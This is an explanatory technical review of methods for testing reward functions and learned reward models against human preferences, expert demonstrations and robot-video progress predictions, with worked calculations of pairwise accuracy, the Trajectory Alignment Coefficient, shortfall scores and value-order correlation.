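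Ties also change the reported win rate. *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026) compared robot demonstrations made with a new method to ones made by remote control. Ten people rated their preferences from −100 to 100, with 0 meaning no preference. The new method won 69.68% of all comparisons and 80.4% of those that weren't ties, which implies that about 13% were ties. Anyone who reports only one of these percentages should say whether it includes ties.

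An answer of "equally good" is a preference that the candidate ought to match, while "can't tell" may only mean that the video was unclear. Knox and colleagues offered both options and left the "can't tell" answers out of their analysis.

*Residual Reward Models* discouraged ties and showed volunteers each clip's true return to help them settle hard cases. In an evaluation, showing the return would partly defeat the purpose, because judges are supposed to provide evidence independent of any reward function. For the same reason, judges shouldn't see the candidate's scores.

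### What simulated experts can test

Many studies replace the judge with a program that picks the trajectory with the higher return under a known true reward. These labels are free, instant and consistent. Even when Muslimani and colleagues asked people to choose between reward functions, they gave them a ranking of 12 trajectories that was presented as a domain expert's but came from the task metric.

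Simulated labels are useful for checking a method's calculations. The true reward must agree with every noise-free label it generated, so a scoring program that gives it less than 100% has a bug. Researchers can also make the reward worse by known amounts and check whether the score falls. But these tests don't show whether people judge by return, notice the relevant differences or answer consistently. If Merk and colleagues had tested their hand-written drone reward on noise-free labels generated from that same reward, it would have scored 100% instead of 60.7%.

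Adding noise makes a simulated judge less perfect, but it doesn't necessarily make the judge more like a person. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, includes simulated judges that choose at random more often when returns are close, give extra weight to the end of a clip, or mistakenly flip some answers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) studies users with different tastes, but it also uses scripted users with *B-Pref*-style noise. The researcher still chooses the kind and amount of error. For example, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill scaled one simulated judge so that its average preference probability was 0.9.

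The evidence on whether simulated labels can replace human ones is mixed. *MENTOR* found similar learning rates with both and concluded that simulated labels could replace human ones in its other experiments. Christiano and colleagues found that human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient on most of their robot tasks. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one competing method did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones, and the paper warns against treating them as interchangeable. All three studies measured how well agents learned, and an agent can learn well from labels that are wrong 10% of the time. But a test that uses the same labels will mark a perfect reward model wrong on about one pair in ten.

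### Keeping the test data separate

A learned reward model may match the preferences it was trained on simply because it was fitted to them. The evaluator therefore needs held-out data, meaning trajectories and judgements that were not used to build the model.

Holding out whole trajectories is safer than holding out random pairs. In a full ranking of 12, each trajectory appears in 11 pairs, so if a random fifth of the pairs go into the test, nearly every trajectory will still appear in the training data. The training pairs can also imply the answers to test pairs. A model that has learned to rank A above B and B above C will also rank A above C, even if it never trained on that pair. But holding out whole trajectories leaves fewer usable pairs. If four of the 12 are held out, 28 pairs remain for training and six for testing, and the other 32 are unusable because they mix the two groups.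 To test on a full set of 66 pairs, the evaluator needs 12 new trajectories.

Hand-written reward functions need the same precaution. In one study, people tuned the weights of a Lunar Lander reward function by hand, and some of them adjusted the weights an average of 44 times while watching the TAC change. A high final TAC on those preferences therefore partly reflected the tuning. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* avoided this problem by training agents on the final reward functions and counting successful landings.

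Test data can also leak into training indirectly. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill scored their learned reward functions on 500 trajectories, which they say they used only for evaluation. But their true reward could not score imagined trajectories directly, so they built a simulated judge to do it. They fitted this judge to the true ranking of the same 500 trajectories, then used its answers to train the reward functions under test. This may have raised the scores in those experiments, but it doesn't affect the experiments in which a language model supplied the labels. Fitting the judge to a separate set of trajectories would have avoided the problem.

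## Measuring agreement with trajectory preferences

Scoring a candidate against judged trajectories takes three steps and no training:

1. Compute each trajectory's return from the candidate's rewards.
2. For every pair the person judged, check which trajectory has the higher return, or whether the returns are equal.
3. Count how often the result matches the person's answer.

Returns depend on the discount factor as well as the rewards, so Muslimani and colleagues test the two together. Suppose one trip earns a reward of 10 at the start and another earns 12 twenty steps later. Without discounting, the second trip has the higher return. With a discount factor of 0.99, its return falls to 12 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 9.8, and the first trip has the higher return. Knox and colleagues say that not discounting is the generally accepted choice for tasks that end, such as car trips. Evaluators should report the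 discount factor with the score, whether or not they discount.

People can also compare gambles, such as the policy that crashes on one trip in ten. Its expected return is easy to compute when the probabilities are known, but estimating it from recordings takes a lot of driving. If a safe trip returns 10 and a crash −50, ten recorded drives have a 35% chance of containing no crash, in which case their average return is the same as for safe driving. The true average is 4, but single drives have a standard deviation of 18, so it takes about 78 drives to bring the 95% margin of error down to 4, the difference in expected return between this gamble and a parked car, which returns 0.

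### Pairwise accuracy and the TAC

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the candidate reward model gives the preferred trajectory the higher return. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) used it to test learned reward models on 400 withheld demonstrations for each type of agent body. The correct order within each pair came from a known true reward, but the calculation is the same when a person provides the order.

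The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) applies Kendall's tau-b, the version of Kendall's tau that adjusts for ties, to the same pairs:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

- P is the number of concordant pairs, where the trajectory the person prefers has the higher return.
- Q is the number of discordant pairs, where it has the lower return.
- X₀ is the number of pairs with equal returns where the person does have a preference.
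- Y₀ is the number of pairs the person calls equal although the returns differ.

The formula leaves out pairs on which the person has no preference and the returns are equal. P + Q + X₀ is therefore the number of pairs on which the person has a preference, and P + Q + Y₀ is the number on which the returns differ. The denominator is the geometric mean of these two totals.

If there are no ties, both totals equal the number of pairs N, and Q = N − P. Writing A for the pairwise accuracy P/N gives:

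TAC = (P − Q)/N = (2P − N)/N = 2A − 1

An accuracy of 50%, the level expected from guessing, becomes a TAC of 0, while 75% becomes 0.5 and 90% becomes 0.8. The two measures carry the same information here, and accuracy is easier to explain to someone outside the field. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) uses the (2P − N)/N form to screen reward functions for a racing game. It bases this form on Kendall's tau-a, which divides by the number of all pairs and so can't reach 1 when there are ties. Two scores called "TAC" may therefore not be comparable if the data contain ties.

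The formula uses only the pairs the person judged, so it doesn't need a full ranking. Standard software for Kendall's tau usually takes two complete lists of scores and compares every pair, so counting P, Q, X₀ and Y₀ directly is safer for a partial set of judgements.

### The driving example, pair by pair

Muslimani and colleagues work through the calculation with the car from the earlier examples. The candidate ranks the gamble above the parked car, and a cautious person ranks them the other way round. Four options make six pairs:

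| Pair | The person prefers | Candidate's returns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe drive or parked | Safe drive | 10 and 0 | Concordant |
| Safe drive or gamble | Safe drive | 10 and 4 | Concordant |
| Safe drive or crash | Safe drive | 10 and −50 | Concordant |
| Parked or gamble | Parked | 0 and 4 | Discordant |
| Parked or crash | Parked | 0 and −50 | Concordant |
| Gamble or crash | Gamble | 4 and −50 | Concordant |

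With P = 5, Q = 1 and no ties, the accuracy is 83% and the TAC is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. If the evaluator had not asked about the parked car and the gamble, this candidate would have had a perfect TAC of 1 on the other five pairs.

Changing the crash penalty while keeping everything else fixed shows how the score behaves:

| Return for a crash | P | Q | X₀ | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −90 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
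| Exactly −90 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Between −90 and 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Exactly 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Between 0 and 10 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |

The TAC changes in jumps, so an engineer who raises the penalty from 1 to 89 sees no improvement in the score, even though the reward function has come much closer to what the person wants. Penalties of 91 and one million both score 1. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* smooths out the jumps so that a reward model can be trained on the score.

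The bottom row is more worrying because a reward function that gives a crash a higher return than staying parked still gets a positive score. It ranks safe driving highest and gets some other easy pairs right, and adding more easy pairs would raise its score further. Knox and colleagues treat any disagreement with a ground-truth preference as a flaw in the reward function, but they add that it doesn't show how serious the flaw is unless the person strongly prefers one trajectory. The TAC gives every pair the same weight, so an evaluator should read the list of discordant pairs as well as the total. Pairs that any acceptable reward function must rank correctly, such as parked versus crash, are better treated as a separate requirement.

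### Ties

Ties in a person's preferences limit the TAC that most candidates can reach. A learned reward model almost never outputs exactly equal returns, so almost every pair of trips the person calls equal adds to Y₀. If the person ties a share t of the pairs and the candidate never ties but gets every other pair right, its TAC is √(1 − t). In the drone study by Merk and colleagues, 7.6% of pairs were ties, so such a candidate could have scored at most √0.924 ≈ 0.96.

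The TAC penalizes ties in the candidate's returns less. With a crash penalty of exactly 90, the parked car and the gamble tie, and the TAC is 0.91. Breaking that tie by coin flip would give a TAC of either 1 or 0.67, or 0.83 on average. The formula therefore slightly favors tying a doubtful pair over guessing its order.

In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) raise a different objection, that tau-b gives no credit for predicting a tie correctly. They studied automatic scores for machine translation, where human raters often give two translations the same mark. Their six-item example also works with car trips. Suppose a person rates four trips equally bad, a fifth better and a sixth the best. Candidate A ties the four bad trips but swaps the top two. Candidate B gets every strict preference right but ranks the four bad trips instead of tying them.

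| Candidate | P | Q | Y₀ | Correct ties | TAC | Accuracy counting ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0.78 | 14/15 = 93% |
| B | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.77 | 9/15 = 60% |

Deutsch and colleagues prefer the measure in the last column, which counts a pair as correct if the candidate matches the person's preference or tie. This makes sense for translation scores but is less convincing for reward models. Training pushes the agent toward the highest return, so an agent choosing among these six trips would take the second-best trip if trained on A and the best if trained on B. It seems better to report tie-aware accuracy alongside the TAC than to replace the TAC with it.

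Tie-aware accuracy also puts candidates that never tie at a disadvantage. To correct for this, Deutsch and colleagues count two scores as tied when they differ by less than a threshold ε, and choose the ε that gives the best result on the test data. That ε doesn't always carry over to new data. A threshold from one year's English–German translations worked about as well on another year's, but the same approach failed for Chinese–English, where the share of ties had risen from 23% to 41%. With a reward model, ε also has to scale with the rewards. Otherwise, doubling every reward changes which pairs count as ties, and therefore the score.

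A constant reward is the extreme case. If all the trajectories have the same length, their returns are identical, so P, Q and Y₀ are all 0 and every preference the person expressed lands in X₀:

TAC = (0 − 0) / √(X₀ × 0) = 0/0

The TAC is undefined, and software typically returns "not a number". Replacing this with 0 would make a reward with no information look like one that orders trajectories at random. Reporting the score as undefined and the pairwise accuracy as 0% is clearer.

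Undefined scores can also distort averages. An evaluator might compute the TAC separately for each judge or type of car, drop the groups where it is undefined and average the rest. If a candidate gives constant returns on the hardest group, that group is then left out of its average. Deutsch and colleagues found this problem with tau-b in a translation competition. The metric MaTESe averaged 0.281 and Metric-X averaged 0.270, but MaTESe's average covered 773 source segments and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 segments, Metric-X scored 0.296.

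### Why shaping leaves the score alone, and when it doesn't

Positive rescaling and potential-based shaping are harmless changes, so a good test should give the same score before and after. Rescaling never changes the order of returns. With shaping, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, and Muslimani and colleagues prove that for trajectories that continue forever, only the potential of the starting state remains:

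G′(τ) = G(τ) − Φ(s₀)

A gamble's expected return falls by the average potential of its starting states. If two gambles have the same distribution over starting states, their expected returns fall by the same amount and keep their order. A pair of single trajectories from the same state is a special case.

Potential-based shaping can change the order of two trajectories when they start in different states. Suppose trip A starts in a garage and has a return of 10, while trip B starts on a motorway ramp and has a return of 6. Let the potential be 8 in the garage and 0 on the ramp. After shaping, A's return is 10 − 8 = 2 and B's is still 6. The optimal policy hasn't changed, because drivers can't choose where they start. But if a person prefers A, this pair switches from concordant to discordant.

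A small difference in the mix of starting states is enough to reverse the order of two policies. Suppose policy A starts in the garage 70% of the time and policy B 50% of the time, with the rest of the starts on the ramp, and their average returns are still 10 and 6. A garage potential of 25 subtracts 17.5 from A's return and 12.5 from B's, leaving −7.5 and −6.5, so B now ranks higher. Muslimani and colleagues prove that some potential can reverse the order whenever the starting distributions differ. The evaluator should therefore check that the two sides of each judged pair have the same starting distribution, though it can vary from pair to pair.

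### Recordings that stop early

The proof doesn't quite apply to real recordings, because they end. If a recording stops after T steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) stays in its return. Muslimani and colleagues trained their Hungry-Thirsty agents in 200-step episodes with a discount factor of 0.99. Since 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134, about 13% of the final state's potential stays in the return, which can be enough to reverse the order of two recordings. For example, two recordings with the same start might have returns of 5 and 4, with the better one ending in a state with potential 0 and the worse one in a state with potential 10. Apart from the starting potential, which is subtracted equally from both, shaping adds nothing to the 5 but raises the 4 to 5.34. For recordings of this length, a pair is certain to keep its order only if the gap in returns is larger than 0.134 times the gap in final potentials.

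Longer recordings help, but with the same discount factor it takes 459 steps to bring the leftover share below 1%. A 20-step clip keeps 82% of the final potential, so shaping can change the scores of short clips a lot. If the trip ends, for example when the car arrives, the designer can remove the leftover term by setting the potential of the terminal state to zero. If only the recording stops, an evaluator who knows the potential can subtract the term. The evaluator can't do this for a learned reward model, because nobody knows what potential it contains, if any.

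Adding the same constant to every reward can also change the TAC when recordings differ in length. Muslimani and colleagues prove that the TAC doesn't change over infinite runs. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, adding 1 to every reward raises every infinite return by 100. But suppose a safe trip takes 100 steps and returns 10, while the recording of the parked car runs for 200 steps and returns 0. Adding 1 per step raises the trip's return from 10 to 73.4 and the parked car's from 0 to 86.6, which reverses their order. For the same reason, a constant reward produces a tie only if the recordings have equal lengths. If the lengths differ, a constant reward of 1 gives the longer recording a higher return.

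Ma and colleagues avoid the length problem by using the average reward per step instead of the discounted return, so adding a constant to the reward raises every average by the same amount. However, shaping no longer cancels. Without the discount weights, each intermediate state contributes −(1 − γ) times its potential to the sum, and the potentials at the start and end of the clip also remain. Their choice is reasonable for very long races, but the proof of invariance doesn't cover it.

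### How far chance can move the score

A test on 100 pairs is a sample, and another 100 pairs would give a somewhat different result. If the pairs are independent, the standard error of the accuracy is √(A(1 − A)/N). For an accuracy of 80%:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

The TAC is twice the accuracy minus one, so its standard error is twice that of the accuracy. The result is 0.60 with a standard error of 0.08, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.44 to 0.76. Halving the standard error takes four times as many pairs.

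Two candidates scored on the same pairs can be compared more precisely than these intervals suggest, because only the pairs on which they differ affect the gap between their scores. Suppose the first gets 80 of 100 pairs right and the second gets 75. If they differ on 15 pairs, with the first right on ten and the second right on five, the gap of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.038. Treating the scores as if they came from separate tests would give 0.059. Even with the smaller error, this gap is weak evidence that the first candidate is better.

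These formulas assume that pairs are independent, as does the theoretical analysis in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Pairs from a single ranking are not independent. With 12 trajectories, one badly wrong return can put 11 of the 66 pairs in the wrong order. Some agreements also follow from others, so they add no new evidence.

The effect is easy to calculate for a candidate that orders n trajectories at random. Without ties, the variance of Kendall's tau is then 2(2n + 5)/(9n(n − 1)). For 12 trajectories, which form 66 pairs, the standard deviation is 0.22. It would be 0.12 if the pairs were independent coin flips, so the 66 pairs are equivalent to only about 20 independent ones. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* drew 1,429 preferences about fast driving from only 56 recordings, which form 1,540 possible pairs. By the same formula, even all 1,540 would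 be equivalent to only about 120 independent pairs for testing a random candidate.

A more realistic error estimate treats the trajectory, not the pair, as the unit. In the jackknife method, the evaluator leaves out one trajectory at a time, recalculates the TAC and measures how much it changes. Suppose a candidate ranks 12 trajectories correctly, except that it puts the worst one at the top. Eleven of the 66 pairs are discordant, so the TAC is 0.67. The formula for independent pairs gives a standard error of 0.09. Leaving out the misplaced trajectory raises the TAC to 1, while leaving out any other lowers it to 0.64, so the jackknife standard error is 0.33. The larger figure is more sensible here because all the discordant pairs involve the same trajectory. If several people judged the trajectories, the evaluator should also leave out one judge at a time, because one person's habits affect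 all of that person's answers.

Mistakes by the judge pull the score towards zero, and collecting more pairs doesn't correct this. If there are no ties and the judge gives the wrong answer on a share e of the pairs, independently of the candidate, the expected score is (1 − 2e) times the score on correct answers. When Ma and colleagues had ten people familiar with the game compare racing agents, the judges agreed with each other 78.54% of the time. If independent mistakes caused all the disagreement, each judge would be wrong on about 12% of pairs, and a perfect reward function would score only about 0.76. Some of the disagreement probably came from real differences in taste, so 0.76 is a rough estimate of the highest expected score.

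The same project shows the problem with using too little data. In each round, the system generated ten reward functions, used the TAC to keep five, trained an agent on each and had a vision-language model compare the agents. Each round produced ten preferences, so when the TAC first became usable, it was based on only ten comparisons among the same five agents. With five trajectories, the TAC of a random ordering has a standard deviation of 0.41, which makes choosing the top five out of ten mostly luck. Ma and colleagues later found that the TAC needed about 100 preferences to predict the vision-language model's preferences between trained agents comfortably better than guessing. They concluded that the filter was unlikely to have improved their results much.

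## Scoring a reward model against expert demonstrations

A recording of an expert's drive shows one way to behave and contains no ratings of the alternatives. To test a candidate reward model with it, the evaluator has to assume how the expert's driving relates to the true reward. The simplest assumption is that the expert drives optimally under the true reward. The candidate then passes if the expert's policy is also optimal under the candidate.

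### The consistent reward set

All the reward functions that pass this test make up the consistent reward set. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations, call it the feasible reward set. Let J_E(R) be the expert's expected return under a reward function R, and J\*(R) the best expected return that any policy can get under R. The set contains every R for which

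J_E(R) = J\*(R)

Membership in the set of rewards that make the expert's behavior optimal is weak evidence that a candidate is good. If every reward is zero, every policy has a return of zero, so all policies are optimal. The all-zero reward therefore passes whether the expert drives well, stays parked or crashes. A stricter pass-or-fail test is based on the aligned reward polytope, which excludes the all-zero reward because it contains only rewards whose optimal policies the person would all accept.

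Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) prove in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that when the reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features, the zero reward can be the only one that makes the expert optimal. For example, suppose the only feature is whether the car brakes, and each decision is considered separately. An expert brakes at red lights and keeps going at green ones. A positive weight would make braking the best choice at green lights too, and a negative weight would make it the wrong choice at red ones, so only a weight of zero makes the expert optimal at both.

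Failing the test is also weak evidence against a reward model. If an expert driver is slow to move off at one green light, their policy is no longer exactly optimal, so even the true reward fails the test.

### Measuring how far the expert falls short

Lazzati and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a number:

shortfall(R) = J\*(R) − J_E(R)

The paper scores a candidate reward function by its (non)compatibility with the expert's demonstrations. This score is zero for every member of the consistent reward set and grows as the expert's behaviour looks worse under the candidate. In the paper's example, an expert can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup, and chooses the muffin. The last row of the table adds what an agent trained on each reward function would lose under the true reward.

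| | True reward | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0.99 |
| Cake | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Soup | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expert's shortfall | 0 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.01 |
| True reward lost by a trained agent | 0 | 0.01 | 2 | 2 |

All three candidates are outside the consistent reward set. The shortfall correctly shows that A is much better than B, but it is the same for A and C. An agent trained on A eats the cake, which the expert likes almost as much as the muffin, while an agent trained on C eats the soup, which the expert hates. The demonstration can't reveal this difference because the expert never touched the cake or the soup. Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that their measure has the same limits as the consistent reward set and that only further information, such as preferences, can overcome them. Here, one comparison between the cake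 and the soup would be enough.

If the expert is good, a large shortfall is a strong reason to reject a candidate reward model, but a small one is only a weak reason to accept it.

### Putting the shortfall on a common scale

The shortfall is in units of reward, so dividing every reward by 100 makes any candidate look 100 times better. Dividing by the range of possible returns fixes this:

normalised shortfall = (best return − expert's return) / (best return − worst return)

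If the best return under the candidate is 10, the expert's is 9 and the worst is 0, the normalised shortfall is (10 − 9)/(10 − 0) = 0.1. Doubling the rewards gives (20 − 18)/(20 − 0), which is also 0.1. Potential-based shaping subtracts the same amount from all three returns if the policies share a starting distribution and no potential is left over at the end. With a starting potential of 5, the returns become 5, 4 and −5, and the normalised shortfall is still 0.1.

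The formula gives 0/0 for the all-zero reward. The evaluator should report the score as undefined and reject the candidate, as with an undefined TAC.

Dividing by the range can also hide a serious fault. Suppose a candidate gives a return of 10 for driving in circles, 0 for the expert's trip and −990 for a crash. The normalised shortfall is 10/1,000 = 0.01, but an agent trained on this candidate would drive in circles. It helps to replace the worst policy with an ordinary poor one, such as the parked car. If the parked car has a return of −10, the score becomes 10/20 = 0.5. The evaluator should choose this reference policy before seeing the scores and use it for every candidate.

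To allow for an imperfect expert, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, let the evaluator state a range for how much return the expert loses compared with an optimal policy. A candidate reward's score is the distance between that range and the expert's shortfall under the reward. In the example with a best return of 10 and an expert's return of 9, the shortfall is 1. If the evaluator expects a loss between 0 and 2, the candidate scores 0, which is the best score. If the expected loss is between 0 and 0.5, it scores 0.5. A minimum loss above zero also rules out the all-zero reward, since no expert can lose any return under it.

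*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) likewise assumes that the designer knows an upper limit on the performance gap. In practice, this limit is hard to supply because it bounds how much true reward the expert loses, and the evaluator doesn't have the true reward.

### The cost of finding the best return

The expert's return is easy to estimate by averaging the returns the candidate assigns to the demonstrations. Lazzati and colleagues use a worst-case bound to calculate how many demonstrations are needed. For trips of 100 steps with every reward between 0 and 1, a bound of this kind requires 877 demonstrations to get within 5 of the true average with 97.5% probability. Testing ten candidates on the same demonstrations raises the number only to 1,337. Most experts are more consistent than the worst case. If their returns have a standard deviation of 10, about 20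 demonstrations are enough for one candidate.

The best return is harder to find because nobody has demonstrated the candidate's optimal policy. The evaluator has to compute it by planning or approximate it by training an agent. This score therefore still requires the most demanding step of the rollout method.

Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm, CATY-IRL, shares some of that cost between candidates. It first explores the environment to learn how actions change the state. It then uses this information to estimate the best return under each candidate and subtracts the expert's average return. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated shortfall is within ε of the correct value. In a small environment with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the number of exploration episodes grows at most in proportion to the following quantity, leaving out logarithmic factors:

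H³SA(S + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Halving the permitted error therefore takes about four times as much exploration. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better if it has to handle every possible reward function.

For large environments, the 2024 paper assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in d known features. The bound then becomes H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε², which doesn't depend on the number of states. This is the main advantage over estimating the whole consistent reward set, which can require observing the expert's choice in every state even under the linear assumption. But the bound grows with H⁵, so doubling the length of a trip can multiply it by 32. The paper calls the linear assumption too strong for many real applications, and it doesn't test the algorithm in experiments.

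The error ε also affects the thresholds for accepting or rejecting a reward model. Suppose the evaluator will accept a shortfall of up to 1 and the estimates are accurate to within 0.3. The evaluator can safely accept a model whose estimated shortfall is below 0.7 and reject one whose estimate is above 1.3, but needs more data for anything in between.

Where planning is impractical, the evaluator has to train an agent on each candidate, and poor training makes the candidate look better. If the best return is 10 and the expert's is 9, but the trained agent reaches only 9.2, the estimated shortfall is 0.2 instead of 1. If the agent reaches 8, the estimate is −1. A real shortfall can't be negative, so a negative estimate shows that training failed.

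Finding a policy that beats the expert under the candidate reward model is more informative than failing to find one. However the evaluator found the policy, the expert's shortfall is at least as large as the gap between the two. The evaluator can then show the policy's behaviour to the expert, whose demonstration was imperfect if they agree that the policy is better. If they disagree, the candidate is wrong.

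### When the evaluator can't explore

Recordings alone may not determine the best return, and exploring to find it may be unsafe. Suppose every recorded driver turns left at the first junction. The candidate reward model gives a reward of 1 at the junction, 1 in the town centre and 0 on the road to the left. The drivers missed a reward of 1 if turning right leads to the town centre, but missed nothing if it leads to the same road as turning left. Lazzati and colleagues use an example with this structure to prove that even infinitely many recordings can't show which case is true, because nobody ever turned right.

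Their offline algorithm instead calculates the smallest and largest shortfalls compatible with the recordings, here 0 and 1. An evaluator can reject a candidate if the smallest shortfall is too large, and accept it only if the largest is small enough. A wide gap between the two shows that the recordings cover too few choices. The method works only in environments with few states.

### How likely the expert's actions would be

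The evaluator can also calculate how probable the expert's actions would be for someone who pursued the candidate reward with occasional mistakes. Let Q\*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A noisily optimal expert chooses a with probability

P(a | s) = exp(βQ\*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ\*(s, b))

The sum runs over all actions available in s, and β sets how reliably the expert picks the better ones. At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the expert almost always picks the best action. Lazzati and colleagues trace this assumption, called Boltzmann rationality, to Ramachandran and Amir (2007). Maximum causal entropy, a related assumption from Ziebart and colleagues (2010), also accounts for the mistakes the expert will make later.

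In the muffin example with β = 1, the expert's choice has a probability of 0.47 under candidate A, 0.11 under candidate B, and 1/3 under the all-zero reward, which is the same as guessing. This solves the problem of the zero reward, since a useful candidate has to score higher than 1/3. Candidate C still gets the same score as A, because the demonstration doesn't show how the cake compares with the soup.

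As with preferences, the evaluator should use held-out demonstrations. The average log probability per decision is also better to report than the probability of a whole trip, which can be tiny even when each decision is likely. A trip of 100 decisions, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about 0.00003.

Doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling β, so the evaluator should fit β separately for each candidate reward model, using demonstrations outside the test set. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the score, because it subtracts the same potential from Q\* for every action in a state.

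This score allows for an imperfect expert, but the expert's mistakes must be random, and mistakes that lose more reward must be rarer than those that lose less. A driver who always brakes late out of habit breaks this assumption, and a candidate that rewards late braking could then score higher than the true reward. Calculating Q\* also requires planning or training.

### Comparing demonstrations with worse trajectories

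In the test that needs the least computation, the evaluator pairs each demonstration with a trajectory known to be worse, then calculates the candidate reward model's pairwise accuracy. This requires no planning. The expert doesn't have to be optimal, as long as each demonstration is better than the trajectory it is paired with.

Karimi, Ho and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on pairs like these in *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery*. They point out that the trajectories can come from non-experts or from the robot itself, and that adding noise to a policy that imitates the expert produces ranked pairs automatically. In their simulations, they generated trajectories with a deliberately flawed motion planner and ranked them by a known true reward. For one task, they used 30 scenes with 30 trajectories each and paired only trajectories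 that began in the same scene, which gives 13,050 pairs. An evaluator should also pair only trajectories that begin in the same scene, because shaping can otherwise reverse the order of a pair.

Policies trained on the resulting reward models did 64% and 45% better than pure imitation in two simulated tasks. Pairs of imperfect trajectories can therefore contain a lot of information about the goal. But Karimi and colleagues used the pairs for training, so their results don't show how well such pairs would identify a bad reward model.

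A candidate reward model can pass this test by rewarding an irrelevant difference between the demonstrations and the worse trajectories. If the worse trajectories all come from a noisy controller, they will probably be jerky, and a candidate that rewards smooth steering will pass even if it ignores the destination. Including a smooth drive to the wrong address among the worse trajectories would reveal this flaw.

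Real failures make better comparisons. *Event2Reward* (2026) tests whether a model prefers success to failure, using 46 successful and 93 failed robot trajectories from the same ten tasks. It presents each pair in random order and also tests the swapped order, since a model that sees both trajectories at once might favour one position. It calculates the margin of error by resampling whole trajectories instead of pairs.

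| Test | What it assumes about the expert | Does it need planning or training? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent reward set | The expert is exactly optimal | Yes |
| Shortfall | The expert is close to optimal, or loses an amount within a known range | Yes |
| Likelihood | The expert makes random mistakes, and costly ones are rarer | Yes |
| Worse trajectories | Each demonstration is better than the trajectory paired with it | No |

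### Scoring predicted progress in robot videos

Many recent reward models for robots take a video and a written instruction, such as "fold the dress", and predict how much of the task is complete at each frame. A designer can reward the robot for each increase in predicted progress. An evaluator can check whether predicted progress rises through a video of an expert doing the task.

*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna et al., 2024) introduced this check along with a method called Generative Value Learning (GVL). GVL gives 30 frames of a video to a general-purpose vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which predicts a completion percentage for each frame. The score, value-order correlation (VOC), is the rank correlation between these predictions and the frames' chronological order. It ranges from −1 to 1.

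Suppose the predictions for five frames are 10%, 30%, 20%, 60% and 100%. Their ranks are 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5, compared with a correct order of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so Spearman's rank correlation is

1 − 6 × 2 / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.9

VOC depends only on the order of the predictions, so predictions of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% get a perfect 1 even if the robot has finished the task by the last frame. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) therefore treats a high VOC on successful videos as evidence about ordering only. According to *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a reward can still be useful without being calibrated, that is, without accurate percentages. But an evaluator who wants to use "90% complete" as a test of success needs accurate percentages.

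VOC also assumes that the expert makes steady progress. A good driver can break this assumption by waiting at a red light or reversing into a parking space. Ma, Hejna and colleagues warn that the score suits tasks with a single correct order of frames, and that it may work poorly for repetitive tasks such as stirring or wiping.

GVL was tested on 20 trajectories from each of 50 robot data sets. Its average VOC was 0.74 on RT-1, a set of human-controlled demonstrations, and 0.51 on Bridge, another such set. On RoboNet, which consists largely of robots moving without a clear goal, it was −0.85. On 250 harder two-armed tasks, the median was 0.12, but it rose to 0.37 when the model first saw one worked example of the same task.

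Ma, Hejna and colleagues use these scores to judge the data as well as the model, so a low score can reflect a problem with either. GVL scored −0.01 on DROID, a large set of household tasks. The researchers found that many of DROID's low-scoring videos had poor camera angles or blocked views. Comparing reward models fairly requires videos that people have already checked for quality.

### A model that only counts frames

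A program that ignores the images and outputs 1/30 for the first frame, 2/30 for the second and so on would have a VOC of 1 on every video. It would also predict complete success for a robot that never moved.

Vision-language models can behave in much the same way. When Ma, Hejna and colleagues gave the models the frames in their original order, their predictions tended to rise steadily whatever the robot did. Successful and failed videos had largely the same VOC scores.

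GVL therefore shuffles the frames before the model sees them. It still labels the first frame as the starting point, because many videos would look just as plausible backwards. The evaluator then puts the predictions back in chronological order and calculates the VOC. The frame-counting program now assigns its percentages in a random order, so its expected VOC is 0. With 30 frames, the standard deviation is about 0.19, so the program might score 0.3 on one video by luck but is very unlikely to average 0.3 over 20 videos.

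Shuffling doesn't remove every shortcut. Ma, Hejna and colleagues note that when the goal is an image of the finished task, a model can produce rising values just by measuring how similar each frame is to that image. It could then give a high score to a robot that ends up in the right pose without moving the object.

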